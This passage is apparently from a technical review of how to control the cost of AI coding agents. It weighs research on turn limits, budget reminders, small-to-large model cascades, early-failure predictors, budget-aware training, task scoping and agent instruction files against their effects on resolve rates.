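| 50th, extended to 75th | 70%, $387 | 64%, $98 | 59%, $174 |
| 25th, extended to 50th | 64%, $324 | 55%, $78 | 57%, $123 |

Of the fixed limits, Gao and Peng recommend the 75th percentile, which cut costs by 24 to 68% and changed resolve rates by −5 to +2 percentage points. Tighter limits lowered resolve rates much more. Gemini's 25th-percentile limit was only 19 turns, and under it the model produced no patch on 63 of the 100 tasks.

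However, the 75th percentile isn't the fixed limit with the lowest cost per solved task for any of the three models. Claude's solutions cost $7.80 each with no limit, $6.30 at the 75th percentile and $5.22 at the 25th. The case for the 75th percentile depends on the cost of additional solutions. Raising Claude's limit from the 25th percentile to the 75th added 11 solutions at about $12 each, and removing the limit added another four at about $35 each. The 75th percentile is therefore the better choice if a fix is worth $20, but having no limit is better if a fix is worth $50.

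Those prices overstate the cost of most deployed agents, because Gao and Peng turned the prompt cache off. In the *TurnCost* simulation, ignoring the cache overstated costs about sevenfold. If the same were true here, Claude's last four solutions would have cost about $5 each, and even a fix worth only $20 would justify removing the limit.

Starting with a low turn limit and extending it to the 75th percentile cost 12 to 24% less than setting the higher limit from the start, with similar resolve rates. Gao and Peng attribute the saving to turns wasted on easy tasks under a high fixed limit. That explanation seems doubtful, because an agent that finishes in 30 turns costs the same under either limit. It is more likely that agents finished sooner because they were working to a lower limit.

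These results come from one run per task and setting, so differences of a few tasks could be due to chance. When Gao and Peng repeated one task ten times, Gemini solved it eight times with the 75th-percentile limit and four times without a limit. The reported costs may also be incomplete. The rules allowed up to three attempts to produce a patch, but three 19-turn attempts on each of Gemini's 63 empty results would take 3,591 turns, more than the reported total of 1,749.

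### Do reminders soften a tight limit?

Gao and Peng estimate that without reminders, Claude would have solved only 24% of the tasks at the tightest limit instead of 60%. They counted how many of the unlimited runs had succeeded within 44 turns and assumed that the harness would discard all unfinished work, but they didn't run Claude at that limit without reminders. Claude would probably solve more than 24% if the harness submitted the code as it stood.

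In a controlled experiment reported in *Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?*, Nabi, Ul Alam and colleagues (2026) found no such benefit. They had Qwen3-Coder-30B repair 136 short Python functions, four times in each condition. The cap was 1,532 tokens, enough for about two attempts at a fix. One condition used an unrelated sentence similar in length to the budget notice, to separate the effect of knowing the budget from the effect of any added text.

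| Condition | Resolve rate | Tokens per solved task |
|---|---|---|
| No cap | 73.5% | 13,720 |
| Cap, no added sentence | 53.5% | 1,179 |
| Cap, unrelated sentence | 60.7% | 992 |
| Cap, with the budget stated | 57.9% | 1,053 |

Stating the budget did 2.8 percentage points worse than the unrelated sentence (95% confidence interval −6.2 to +0.7). A countdown after every turn did no better than a neutral message.

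The two studies may be compatible. In the first, an agent that reached the limit before declaring itself done could end up with no patch. In the second, the model submitted a complete program on every turn, so it had no unfinished work to lose. A reminder is probably most useful when the agent has to leave itself time to submit. A model can also plan around turns more easily than tokens, which it can't count reliably.

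Nabi and colleagues also show that tokens per solved task can be a misleading measure on its own. The cap cut that figure to about a twelfth but lowered the share of tasks solved by 20 percentage points. Without the cap, the quarter of runs that reached the safety ceiling of 40,000 tokens used most of the tokens. A cap of 10,000 would probably have saved most of those tokens while stopping far fewer successful runs.

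### Trying a small model first

A second attempt can also go to a different model. In a timeout cascade, a small model tries the task first, and a large one starts from scratch if the small one fails or runs out of time. If an attempt costs *s* with the small model and *L* with the large one, and the small model succeeds with probability *p*, the average cost is

s + (1 − p)·L

This is cheaper than using the large model alone when s < p·L. For example, a small model that solves 40% of the tasks has to cost less than 40% as much as the large one. In practice it has to be cheaper still, because the tasks it fails are the harder ones, which tend to cost more to run on the large model.

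Zhou, Sviridov and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Inference Cost of Coding Agents with Timeout Cascades*, estimate that trying GLM-4.7-Flash first and falling back to GLM-4.7 would save 16.4% of GPU-hours on 466 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. A router that knew the human difficulty ratings in advance, and sent hard tasks straight to the large model, would save an estimated 17.9%. They calculated both figures by combining records from a single run of each model on each task, without running either system.

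The timeout itself contributed little. The best setting was 120 minutes, the longest tested and the ordinary time limit for any run. Shorter timeouts saved less because they stopped the small model on tasks it would have solved. Most switches to the large model must therefore have followed a failed attempt, which the simulation detected with the benchmark's own tests. A deployed system with weaker tests would accept some of the small model's wrong patches.

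The cascade also increased the average time per task from 41.6 minutes to 84.5, which is acceptable for work that runs overnight but not for a developer who is waiting.

### Small budgets and newer models

The models in Gao and Peng's experiment date from 2025. Newer models often get more out of a large budget, so a limit that suited an older model may now stop useful work.

The broadest evidence comes from *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), a UK AI Security Institute study of up to 12 models on seven benchmarks. Newer models usually scored higher at large token budgets, mainly because they could solve harder tasks and solved them more reliably. Small-budget tests can miss much of that progress. On the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath, raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens increased scores by an average of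 11.7 percentage points.

The gains were much smaller on the two software benchmarks. Raising the budget from 16 million tokens to 30 million added 0.3 points on SWE-bench Pro, and raising it from 7.3 million to 10 million added 1.3 points on TerminalBench, a set of command-line tasks. The starting budgets were already generous, since 16 million tokens corresponds to about 250 turns. These small gains are therefore a reason against extending runs to 400 turns, but they don't support stopping at turn 64.

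McFadyen and colleagues also compared one long run with ten short ones on the same total budget, counting a task as solved if any of the ten succeeded. On SWE-bench Pro, the long run did better until the total reached 23 to 30 million tokens, or 2 to 3 million per short run, when the short runs pulled ahead. Splitting the budget helped newer models less, and it gave Claude Opus 4.6 no advantage on TerminalBench even at the largest budget. Early restarts therefore look worse for newer models than for older ones.

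Some tasks cost more than ordinary limits allow. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) notes that many coding benchmarks cap spending at around $1 to $10 per task. Epoch AI and METR allow far more on MirrorCode, a benchmark in which an agent has to rebuild a whole program without seeing its source code, and one run cost $2,600. Claude Opus 4.7 solved 56% of the benchmark. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 466* that it completed one task for $251. Epoch AI and METR estimate that the same task would take a person 2 to 17 weeks. A $10 cap would have stopped that run after 4% of its spending.

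Some runs would fail even with a larger budget. *Agent in a Bottle* (2026) asked agents to build cheap programs that could do a task the underlying model can do directly. When the harness stopped enforcing the budget, Claude Opus 5's score on one task rose from 0.713 to 0.929, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. But most agents fell short for reasons other than the budget. *BeyondSWE* (2026) found that success rose with token use at first, then flattened or fell. This is weaker evidence against large budgets, because differences in task difficulty could explain it.

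Teams that already enforce a limit can't tell from their records how many successes it prevents. A run stopped at turn 64 might have succeeded at turn 70, or might never have succeeded. To find out, a team could let a random sample, perhaps one run in twenty, continue to a much higher limit, then divide the extra spending by the number of extra solutions. If an extra solution costs less than it is worth, the limit is too low. The team would need to repeat the test when it changes models.

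## Can anyone tell early that a run will fail?

A fixed limit stops good and bad runs at the same point. If someone could tell at turn 15 that a run was going to fail, the harness could stop it there and let the others continue. The risk is a false abort, where the harness stops a run that would have succeeded. A successful run has to get past every check, so a small chance of a false abort at each check can add up.

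The easiest predictor to set up is the agent itself, since it already has the whole history.

### Forecasts before the run

Bai and colleagues tested whether an agent can predict, before starting a task, how many tokens it will use. Each of their eight models had its usual tools and could explore the repository and run commands, but the prompt asked for a token estimate instead of a fix. Each model made three forecasts for each of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified.

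The correlation between the models' forecasts and actual token use was never higher than 0.39, which was for Claude Sonnet 4.5's output tokens. Even that accounts for only about 15% of the variation. All eight models also tended to guess too low, especially for input tokens, where forecasts stayed small even when the actual totals were in the millions. A developer who set caps from these forecasts would stop many runs too early.

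Forecasting also costs money. GPT-5.2's forecast cost less than 6% of what the task cost, and Sonnet 4.5's cost about a third. For Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4, the forecast cost more than twice as much as the task, so forecasting could not have saved money.

Bai and colleagues suggest using cost forecasts as a rough warning, for example to ask a person to approve a task that looks expensive. That seems reasonable at GPT-5.2's price. But the forecasts don't predict whether a run will fail, and they can't account for anything that happens during it.

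### Asking at every turn

In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked for a new estimate after every turn. They recorded an agent working on a task, then replayed the recording one turn at a time, asking the same model whether the agent could still finish within a given budget. The model had to give a range for what the rest of the task would use, or answer "impossible". Since the run was already over, the researchers knew the right answer.

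They tested GPT-5.2 Instant, Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3-235B in four environments: SWE-bench, Sokoban (a box-pushing puzzle), questions that take several searches to answer, and a simulated warehouse business with limits on money, time and storage.

In all 20 combinations of model and environment, the models underestimated the remaining cost more often than they overestimated it. On SWE-bench, the share of predicted ranges that contained the true cost varied from 6.5% (Qwen3) to 44.3% (GPT-5.2). On runs that eventually failed, the models still predicted success more than 70% of the time after 60% of the budget was gone. That rate fell sharply only in the last fifth of the run.

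A late alarm can still save some money, because the last turns are usually the most expensive. In the earlier 80-turn example, stopping at turn 64 would save about 30% of the input cost.

Training can improve these answers, but the improvement seems narrow. After fine-tuning on Sokoban, the small model Qwen2.5-7B was about 90% accurate at judging whether a puzzle was still solvable. Before training, it scored 25.5%, below the 50% it would have scored by giving the same answer every time. When Lin and colleagues trained the same model on SWE-bench, its accuracy reached only 28.9%, and almost half of its answers were not in the required format.

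### How many good runs would this stop?

Lin and colleagues then calculated the effect of having a harness stop each run at its first "impossible". Depending on the model, this would have saved 28 to 64% of the tokens used by failed runs and lowered the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points.

That loss is smaller than independent false alarms would cause. Opus 4.7 gave a false alarm on 2.2% of checks. If these errors were independent, a good run with 12 checks would pass them all with probability 0.978¹² ≈ 0.77, so the harness would stop about 23% of good runs. At GPT-5.2's false-alarm rate of 6.6%, it would stop about 56%.

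The paper's breakdown by environment explains most of the difference. Of the 562 false alarms across the five models, 545 came from the warehouse simulation and none from SWE-bench. The alarms probably also clustered within runs, because a model that wrongly predicts failure at one check is likely to do so again at the next. Each warehouse run had ten checks, so Opus's 50 false alarms, all in the warehouse, could have come from as few as five runs.

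The overall trade therefore says little about coding. These are the results for SWE-bench alone:

| Model | Failed runs stopped | Tokens saved on failed runs | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 12 of 27 | 19.5% | 0 of 512 checks |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 7 of 18 | 29.1% | 0 of 512 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8 of 20 | 45.2% | 0 of 512 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 12 of 20 | 50.7% | 0 of 512 |
| Qwen3-235B | 5 of 40 | 7.0% | 0 of 512 |

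The zero false-alarm counts are encouraging, but they are weaker evidence than they seem because the 512 checks covered only about 70% of the available turns for Opus and about 14% for Qwen3. Any false alarms on the other turns were not counted. The paper describes the checks as coming from successful runs, but they seem to include failed ones too. On Sokoban, it lists 1,038 checks for Qwen3, which solved only 9 of its 128 puzzles. If the warehouse counts also include failed runs, Opus's false-alarm rate there was about 7.8%, twice the reported 3.9%, because half of those runs had unreachable targets.

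Lin and colleagues also replayed recorded runs rather than controlling live ones, so no harness stopped a run. An agent might work differently if it had to consider giving up after every turn. The researchers leave live estimation to future work.

The cost of asking could be a bigger problem. In the earlier 40-turn example, where the input cost 49 cents, a separate question after every turn would add about 35 cents even with a working cache, because the model would have to read the history again each time. The savings would be much smaller. Failed runs made up 32% of spending in the 60-task profile of Claude Code with Opus 4.8, so saving 29% of that would cut the total by about 9%. A harness would have to ask only occasionally, or let the agent answer in the same response as its next action.

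### Comparing a run with earlier ones

Another approach is to give the agent examples of similar tasks that it has already solved. Guo, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *EET*, do this in four steps:

1. After each successful run, a model condenses the history into a short record of the problem, the main steps, and how confident it is in the solution and why.
2. When a new task arrives, a text search finds the record with the most similar description. If it is similar enough, the harness adds it to the prompt.
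3. After every edit and every test run, the agent scores its confidence that the current code solves the issue, from 0 to 100. Above 90, it stops.
4. Some agents write several candidate patches and then choose one. For these, the model also scores each finished patch. A score above 90 means that no more patches are needed, and a score below 40 means that the task is probably too hard to be worth another try.

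Most of these stops happen because the work looks finished. The agent gives up on a task only when the score is below 40, and even then it submits one of the patches it has, so a mistaken low score doesn't necessarily lose a solution. The store also contains no failed runs to show what a hopeless run looks like.

Guo and colleagues tested EET on SWE-bench Verified with three agents (Agentless, mini-SWE-agent and Trae Agent), each using GPT-5 mini and DeepSeek-V3.2. Total cost fell by 19 to 55%, while the resolve rate changed by between −0.2 and +7.8 percentage points. The savings were larger for the two agents that write several patches. Agentless normally writes four per task, and with EET it wrote between two and three on average. (The paper reports early stops on only 9 to 14% of tasks. That figure must leave some out, because a reduction of this size requires stopping early on at least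 half of them.)

For Trae Agent with GPT-5 mini, the researchers also tested the records and the stopping rules separately. The table compares each version with the unmodified agent.

| Version | Cost | Resolve rate |
|---|---|---|
| Records and stopping rules | −28.2% | no change |
| Stopping rules only | −58.9% | −10.4 points |
| Records only | +3.1% | +0.4 points |

The agent could stop early without losing solutions when it had a similar solved task to compare with, but it was far too ready to stop otherwise.

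The stopping rule mattered much less for mini-SWE-agent, which writes only one patch. On 100 tasks that Guo and colleagues used to choose the settings, adding the rule to an agent that already had the records lowered the cost only from $3.16 to $3.10, so most of this agent's 19% saving probably came from the records. In one Django task, for example, the record pointed to the faulty function and saved the agent a search. Lowering the rule's threshold from 90 to 80 cut the number of solved tasks from 24 to 12 and saved only another 26 cents.

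Guo and colleagues also compared EET with a turn limit set at the 25th percentile of past runs and extended once to the 50th. On average, the turn limit cut costs by 41.4% and lowered the resolve rate by 10.7 points, while EET cut costs by 31.8% and raised the resolve rate by 2.7 points. But EET's average includes Agentless, which has a fixed workflow and can't use a turn limit. In the four combinations tested with both methods, EET cut costs by 25.9% and left the resolve rate almost unchanged.

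EET still performed better than the turn limit. With mini-SWE-agent and GPT-5 mini, it solved 70 more tasks and cost $5 more, or about 7 cents per extra solution. But this turn limit was a weak baseline. In Gao and Peng's experiments, a limit extended from the 50th percentile to the 75th lost far fewer solutions than this one did.

EET's main weakness is its need for a history of solved tasks. In a test on 50 tasks, a store of 50 records had a close enough match for only 8 of them, and EET cut the cost by 8%. The full store had a match for 24 and cut the cost by 18%. The records don't have to come from the same project. On 50 tasks from repositories outside the store, the cost fell by 24% and the agent still solved 14% of the tasks.

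### A guard against loops

The TokenEconomizer controller built by Li and colleagues also learns from earlier tasks, but it doesn't ask the agent how confident it is. It has three parts. One adds short facts about the repository to the prompt, such as which command runs the tests. Another removes the descriptions of tools that the agent doesn't need. The third is a guard against unproductive loops, and it works like this:

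1. **Set a turn budget.** The guard takes the 90th percentile of the number of turns in successful past runs in the same repository, and multiplies it by 1.25. If 90% of successful runs took 40 turns or fewer, the budget is 50.
2. **Look for warning signs.** After each tool call, a simple program checks for repeated errors, a large number of errors, or a run that has gone over its budget. It recognises repeated errors by the same rule as in the 60-task profile, and it uses no model calls.
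3. **Ask a judge.** If there is a warning sign, a model reads a summary of the last 24 actions and decides whether the agent is stuck or still making progress. The judge sees commands, edited file names and errors, but not the task or the code. The guard consults it at most once every five turns, and less often after it has found progress.
4. **Redirect.** If the judge is at least 70% confident that the agent is stuck, the guard sends the agent a short message that describes the loop and suggests trying something different.
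5. **Stop.** If the pattern returns and the judge again finds the agent stuck, the guard ends the run.

There is also a forced stop that the judge can't block. It applies when a run reaches 2.5 times its budget with many edits, at least six error outputs, and at least a fifth of its failures repeating earlier ones.

Going over budget does not by itself stop a run, and the guard redirects a run before stopping it. This caution makes sense because most successful runs in the 60-task profile also repeated an error. Separate budgets for each repository also make sense, because no single turn limit would have separated successful runs from failed ones on both Matplotlib and Sphinx. In that profile, failed runs averaged 45 turns on Matplotlib and successful runs averaged 20, while on Sphinx the averages were 36 and 31.

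In one Sphinx task, Opus 4.8 edited the same file 11 times in 18 turns without running a test. After a redirect, it ran the tests and finished at turn 31, while the plain agent took 42 turns. In an xarray task with a budget of about 10 turns, the guard stopped the run at turn 25. The plain agent also failed, after 32 turns.

Li and colleagues ran each part alone on 277 SWE-bench tasks in Claude Code, three times per setting. The costs include the controller's own model calls.

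| Part | Cost, Sonnet 5 | Tasks solved | Cost, Opus 4.8 | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 74.7% | – | 74.0% |
| Repository facts | −11.8% | 77.3% | −14.3% | 74.2% |
| Tool removal | −13.2% | 74.3% | −17.7% | 73.5% |
| Loop guard | −7.1% | 76.2% | −5.4% | 72.6% |
| All three | −23.6% | 76.0% | −30.9% | 73.0% |

The guard, which detects failure, was the least valuable of the three parts because it helps only when something goes wrong and it detects the problem. The other two, information on how to run the tests and fewer tool descriptions, help on every task.

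The guard doesn't often detect that a run will fail. Working alone, it redirected about one run in ten and stopped only 8 to 10 of the 277, although about 70 fail in a typical round. Intervening so rarely makes it fairly safe, but perhaps not completely. With Opus, the agent solved 1.4 percentage points fewer tasks, or about four, and the experiment can't show whether the guard caused this. The guard also used the benchmark's hidden tests to learn which past runs had succeeded. A company would need its own signal, such as whether a developer merged the change.

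### Reading the model's internal state

Signs of failure may appear inside the model before they appear in its behaviour. As a model writes an action, each layer of its network produces a long list of numbers called a hidden state. A probe is a small formula that turns those numbers into a prediction. In *Doomed from the Start*, Ruan, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained probes on recorded runs to predict whether the agent would eventually fail.

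They used three small open-weight models, Qwen-2.5-7B, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-1.7B, in a text-based crafting game and a simulated online shop. The probes gave useful predictions from the first turn in most combinations of model and environment. Predictions based only on behaviour, such as errors and response length, were barely better than chance on the first turn and became informative around the third or fourth. By then, more than a third of the runs had finished.

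The harness checks the probe after each of the first six turns and stops the run if the predicted risk is too high. Ruan and colleagues set the thresholds for all six checks together because false aborts accumulate. If two checks each stop 2% of good runs, they stop 2% in total when they stop the same runs, but 4% when they stop different ones. The method tries thousands of combinations and picks the one that saves the most while keeping a chosen share of good runs.

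| Good runs to keep | Generated tokens saved |
|---|---|
| 90% | 25 to 60% |
| 95% | 14 to 45% |
| 97% | 7 to 32% |

Keeping 90% of good runs lowers the cost per success in every case, but the lost solutions can be worth more than the savings. Suppose 100 runs cost $1 each and half succeed. If the probes save 25% of the cost and lose a tenth of the successes, the developer saves $25 and loses five solutions, or $5 saved per lost solution. If a bug fix is worth $20, the developer loses more than they save. Even a 60% saving would be only $12 per lost solution.

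Ruan and colleagues also calculate how many successful runs are needed to check such a guarantee. If a method stops none of the *n* successful runs in a test, we can say with 95% confidence that it keeps at least a share 0.05^(1/*n*) of good runs. Showing that it keeps at least 95% takes 59 successful runs, 98% takes 149, and 99% takes 299. Opus 4.7 solved 46 SWE-bench tasks in Lin and colleagues' study, so even if a method stopped none of those runs, the result would support a guarantee of only about 94%.

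These savings may not carry over to coding agents, because the runs lasted at most 20 turns and the models were far smaller than those developers normally use for coding. Customers of closed models can't read hidden states, so the provider would have to run the probes.

### Training an agent to keep to a budget

An agent could also learn to change how it works when the budget is small. Lamb, Golinski and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5 models with 4 and 9 billion parameters to do this in *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints*. The agents wrote Python to carry out requests in simulated phone and web apps, under a budget of turns, tokens or app calls. After every turn, the harness showed them the total budget and what was left.

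Showing a model its budget did not reliably keep it within the limit. The untrained 9B model completed only 37% of tasks within a 36-turn budget, and the 4B model completed 19%. Under token budgets, the 9B model exceeded the limit in more than half of its runs.

Lamb and colleagues compared ten ways of including the budget in the training reward. In one of the simplest, called Gate, the agent gets 1 for succeeding within the budget and 0 for anything else, so an agent that is going to fail loses nothing by continuing past the limit. A variant called Gate-Neg gives −1 for any overspending, so an agent that expects to fail does better by stopping before the limit.

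Consistent with those incentives, agents trained with Gate-Neg generally stayed within budget most often but solved somewhat fewer tasks. Their success rate within the budget was on average 6.0 percentage points below that of the best method for each budget, compared with 3.3 points for Gate and 2.9 for Dual, a more complex reward.

Cutting off training runs at the limit did worse, by an average of 7.6 points. Lamb and colleagues suggest that runs which continue past the limit help training because the model can learn from the later actions. A team that trains its own agents may therefore want a softer limit in training than in use.

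The best of the trained agents also made more app calls per turn when they had fewer turns, about 1.9 with a budget of 10 turns compared with 1.5 or 1.6 with a budget of 32. A model trained only to succeed made about one call per turn at any budget. The better methods also worked with budgets that were not in the training data, and on another benchmark without retraining. But each agent learned to manage only one kind of budget, and Lamb and colleagues didn't test the method on large repositories.

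### What each method needs

| Method | Requirements | Reported saving | Effect on success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking the agent (Lin and colleagues) | An extra question during the run | 7 to 51% of tokens in failed SWE-bench runs | No false alarms in the sampled checks |
| Records of past tasks (Guo and colleagues) | Solved tasks similar to the new one | 19 to 55% of total cost | −0.2 to +7.8 points |
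| Loop guard (Li and colleagues) | Past runs in the same repository, with outcomes | 5 to 7% of total cost | −1.4 to +1.5 points |
| Probes (Ruan and colleagues) | Hidden states and several hundred labelled runs | 25 to 60% of generated tokens, not on coding | Designed to lose up to 10% of successes |
| Budget training (Lamb and colleagues) | Access to the model's weights, and a training set-up | No directly comparable figure | More tasks solved within the budget |

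The savings are shares of different totals, so they can't be ranked. A developer who uses a closed model can use only the first three methods. The loop guard is probably the safest of these to start with, since it redirects the agent before it stops anything. Records of past tasks could help more, but mainly for teams whose agents write several patches per task and whose new tasks resemble old ones.

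Any team can measure false aborts (stopped runs that would have succeeded) before it lets a predictor stop real work. The harness runs the predictor on live tasks and records when the predictor would have stopped each run, but lets every run finish. If the predictor would have stopped none of 59 successful runs, the team can be fairly confident that it would stop at most 5% of successful runs in the future. A few hundred runs should also show how much money the predictor would have saved.

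Knowing that a run will fail isn't enough to decide what to do next. *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?* (2026) argues that predictors should predict the cause of a failure as well as the failure. If the agent has taken a wrong approach to an easy bug, a fresh attempt may work. If the model is too weak, the task should go to a stronger one, and if the agent lacks a password, a person has to supply it.

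*Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart* (2026) predicts at every step whether a run will fail, and gives the same model a second attempt that keeps the edits from the first. The researchers trained the predictor by replaying old runs and testing the code at intermediate points, so it learned from each run's progress as well as its outcome. Keeping the edits should reduce the repeated exploration that makes early restarts wasteful, but it could also preserve the mistake that made the first attempt fail.

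## Does a narrower task cost less, and do agents stay inside it?

The limits so far restrict how long an agent works. A developer can also narrow the task by stating the intended result, the files and tools the agent may use, what must not change, and how to tell when the work is done. The table compares the original prompt for the leap-year bug with a more specific version of the earlier bounded goal.

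| | Vague: "The date parser fails on leap years, please fix it." | Scoped |
|---|---|---|
| Result | Unclear which dates should work | 29 February is valid in 2024 and 2000, and invalid in 1900 and 2023 |
| Files and tools | Anything the agent can reach | Edit `dates.py`, add tests to `test_dates.py`, run the tests, install nothing |
| Must not change | Nothing stated | Function names, error messages, existing tests |
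| Completion | The agent's own judgement | All four dates give the right result, and every older test passes |

The four dates are probably the most useful part. The agent can turn them into tests, and they rule out the wrong fix that treats every fourth year as a leap year.

### What a fuller description saves

In *Can your AI agent be cheaper?*, Smékal (2026) measured the effect of such details in 2,700 runs of Kimi K3 on five tasks from SWE-bench Verified. The full description of each task had eight sections, including a user story (who needs the change and why), acceptance scenarios (concrete cases with the expected result), requirements, edge cases and success criteria. Nine other versions left out one or more sections. Another contained only the raw output of the failing tests, and the last contained only the finished fix with an instruction to apply it. Each version of each task ran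 15 times at each of three thinking-effort settings, which control how much the model reasons before it acts.

Cutting the full description down to its heading and user story raised the cost by 29.7% and the number of turns by 16.4%. The 90% interval for the cost increase runs from 5.1% to 58.7%, and the 95% interval just includes zero. The cost rose by 13% to 24% on four of the tasks and by 115% on the fifth, so the average doesn't reliably indicate the increase on any one task.

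Leaving out the acceptance scenarios increased the number of turns by 7.0%, and no other single section had a clear effect. Leaving out the requirements, success criteria, edge cases, key entities or assumptions made no measurable difference. The success criteria were largely a more general version of the scenarios, so the agent seems to have needed little beyond the concrete cases. The raw test output, which shows exactly what fails but explains nothing, was the cheapest realistic version on four of the five tasks at low effort.

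A full description was roughly 500 to 800 tokens longer than the bare user story. At Claude Sonnet 4.6's prices, 500 extra tokens would by themselves add less than a cent to a 40-turn run.

None of the cuts measurably changed the success rate, but the model solved four of the five tasks at least 98% of the time, which left almost no room for improvement. A better description might matter more on tasks that the model often fails.

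Thinking effort affected cost more than the description did. The average run cost about 12 cents at low effort and 56 cents at the maximum. Leaving out the acceptance scenarios increased the number of turns by 20.1% at low effort but only 2.1% at the maximum, where the model reasoned at length with or without them. A clear description is therefore most useful when the effort setting is low.

Vague tasks are also more likely to hit a turn limit. Smékal first used a limit of 60 turns, which stopped 112 runs, disproportionately those with sparse descriptions. Smékal repeated those runs with a limit of 120 turns, and 108 of them finished successfully. A team that lowers its turn limit without improving its prompts may lose mostly poorly described tasks.

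### Predicting the cost from one cheap run

Smékal also tested whether one cheap run, a probe, can predict what a new task will cost with other descriptions and effort settings. Past tasks show how much more or less each combination usually costs than the average. The prediction for a new task is then

cost of the probe × usual cost of the other combination ÷ usual cost of the probe's combination.

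If the probe costs 11 cents, and the other combination has usually cost five times as much, the prediction is 55 cents.

One probe cost 11 cents on average and reduced the typical error from 161% to 36%. Ten probes reduced it only to 25%. The correlation with the cost of individual runs was 0.72, much higher than the 0.39 that Bai and colleagues found for the best of the models' own forecasts.

To set a budget that covers the typical cost of 90% of the combinations, a developer would have to multiply the prediction by 1.9. In the example, that gives about $1.05. Individual runs vary around the typical cost, so a hard cap would have to be higher.

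A probe is a full attempt at the task, and on these tasks it would nearly always have succeeded. If the probe fixes the bug, the team has no need to estimate the cost of a second run. The method makes more sense for a job that a team repeats with the same prompt, such as a nightly dependency update.

### Planning the change before making it

An agent can also narrow the task itself once it has found the relevant code. In FlowPlan, the planning method that Sepidband and colleagues built for Claude Code, the agent works through four stages:

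1. **Locate.** It opens a diagram of one function, which shows either the branches between blocks of code or where each variable gets and passes on its value. It marks the part that seems to be at fault.
2. **Plan.** It records the change it intends to make to the diagram, such as adding a check before line 272.
3. **Edit and check.** It edits the code. A program rebuilds the diagram and compares the actual change with the planned one.
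4. **Verify.** The program checks the whole plan and lists any function that the agent changed without planning to.

The table gives the results for the version that uses branches.

| Benchmark | Model | Tokens, relative to plain Claude Code | Resolve rate, plain | Resolve rate, with planning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro | Haiku 4.5 | 0.47 | 43.0% | 46.8% |
| SWE-bench Pro | Sonnet 5 | 0.72 | 52.5% | 56.3% |
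| SWE-bench Verified | Haiku 4.5 | 0.32 | 61.0% | 58.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Sonnet 5 | 0.73 | 73.9% | 70.6% |
| SecBench (security flaws in C and C++) | Haiku 4.5 | 0.68 | 29.0% | 30.8% |
| SecBench (security flaws in C and C++) | Sonnet 5 | 0.94 | 37.9% | 42.0% |

None of the differences in resolve rate is statistically significant. About three quarters of Haiku's savings on the two SWE-bench sets came after the first edit, when the plain agent made about 31 more calls. On SecBench, the plain agent made only about 15 calls per run, so there was less to cut.

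The final check confirms only that the agent followed its plan, not that the plan was right. Across 1,090 runs with Haiku, 91% of the edits matched the agent's plan, but only 39% of the plans matched the benchmark's own fix, and another 21% matched it in part. A plan that differs from the benchmark's fix can still work, but some of these runs must have stopped promptly with a wrong patch.

A much simpler restriction did almost as well. Sepidband and colleagues also tested an instruction, taken from earlier research, that forbids the agent to run any code. It cut token use by 19 to 44% across the six combinations, again with no significant change in the resolve rate. With Sonnet 5 on SWE-bench Verified it saved more than FlowPlan did, and the agent solved 75.2% of the tasks. The drawback is that the agent can no longer run the completion test, so the harness or a person has to do it. (Removing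 descriptions of unneeded tools, as in TokenEconomizer, is a milder way to narrow the choice of tools.)

### Instruction files

Many projects keep standing instructions for agents in a file called AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, which the harness loads at the start of every run. Vendors recommend these files, but there is only weak evidence that they help an agent finish its task.

Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, tested four models: Sonnet 4.5 in Claude Code, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.1 mini in Codex, and Qwen3-30B-Coder in Qwen Code. They used 300 SWE-bench tasks and 138 new ones from less familiar projects whose developers had written such a file. Files that a model had generated raised the cost by 20 to 23% and lowered the success rate by 0.5 to 2 percentage points, a difference that could easily be chance. Files by developers raised the success rate by 2.4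 points, which is also within chance, and the cost by 19% on average. (The paper calls 19% the maximum, but its own cost figures make it the average, with an increase of about 42% for GPT-5.2.)

The agents followed the file's instructions, so they ran more tests, searched more and read more files. This work, rather than reading the file itself, accounted for most of the extra cost. The developers' files averaged 641 words, or perhaps 850 tokens. Re-reading that much text in a 45-turn run costs about 1.4 cents at Sonnet's prices, whereas the average cost with Sonnet 4.5 rose by 15 cents.

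Khatri (2026), *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, also found that context files had no measurable effect on success, testing Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code and GPT-5.5 in Codex on up to 17 tasks. With so few tasks, the experiment would often miss even a large effect. The near misses Khatri inspected are more informative. In most of them, the agent failed because it wrote faulty code or chose the wrong design, which no fact about the repository would have fixed.

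A warning in one compiler project's instruction file, that the full test suite takes more than 20 minutes, did seem to save time. Claude Code ran the full suite an average of 2.4 times per run with the file and 3.7 times without it, and runs with the file were about 23% shorter. The comparison covers only five tasks and the difference could be chance, but the warning plausibly helped, because an agent can't tell that a test suite is slow until it has started it.

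### Information that helps, and information that is only more to read

A line in an instruction file is worth including if it saves more turns than it adds. In the earlier 40-turn example, a 50-token line costs about 0.07 cents to read and re-read, while a late turn costs about 1.7 cents in input. The line therefore pays for itself if it saves one turn in every 23 runs. But if it causes one unnecessary turn in every run, that turn costs 23 times as much as the line, so a file's effect on the agent's behavior matters more than its length.

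Facts that an agent would otherwise discover slowly or not at all are worth including in the file, such as an exact failing case, a slow test suite or an unusual tool. In Gloaguen and colleagues' experiments, agents used the package manager uv 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and almost never otherwise. Repository overviews are less suitable, since they did not help agents reach the relevant files in fewer turns, presumably because agents can already list and search the files.

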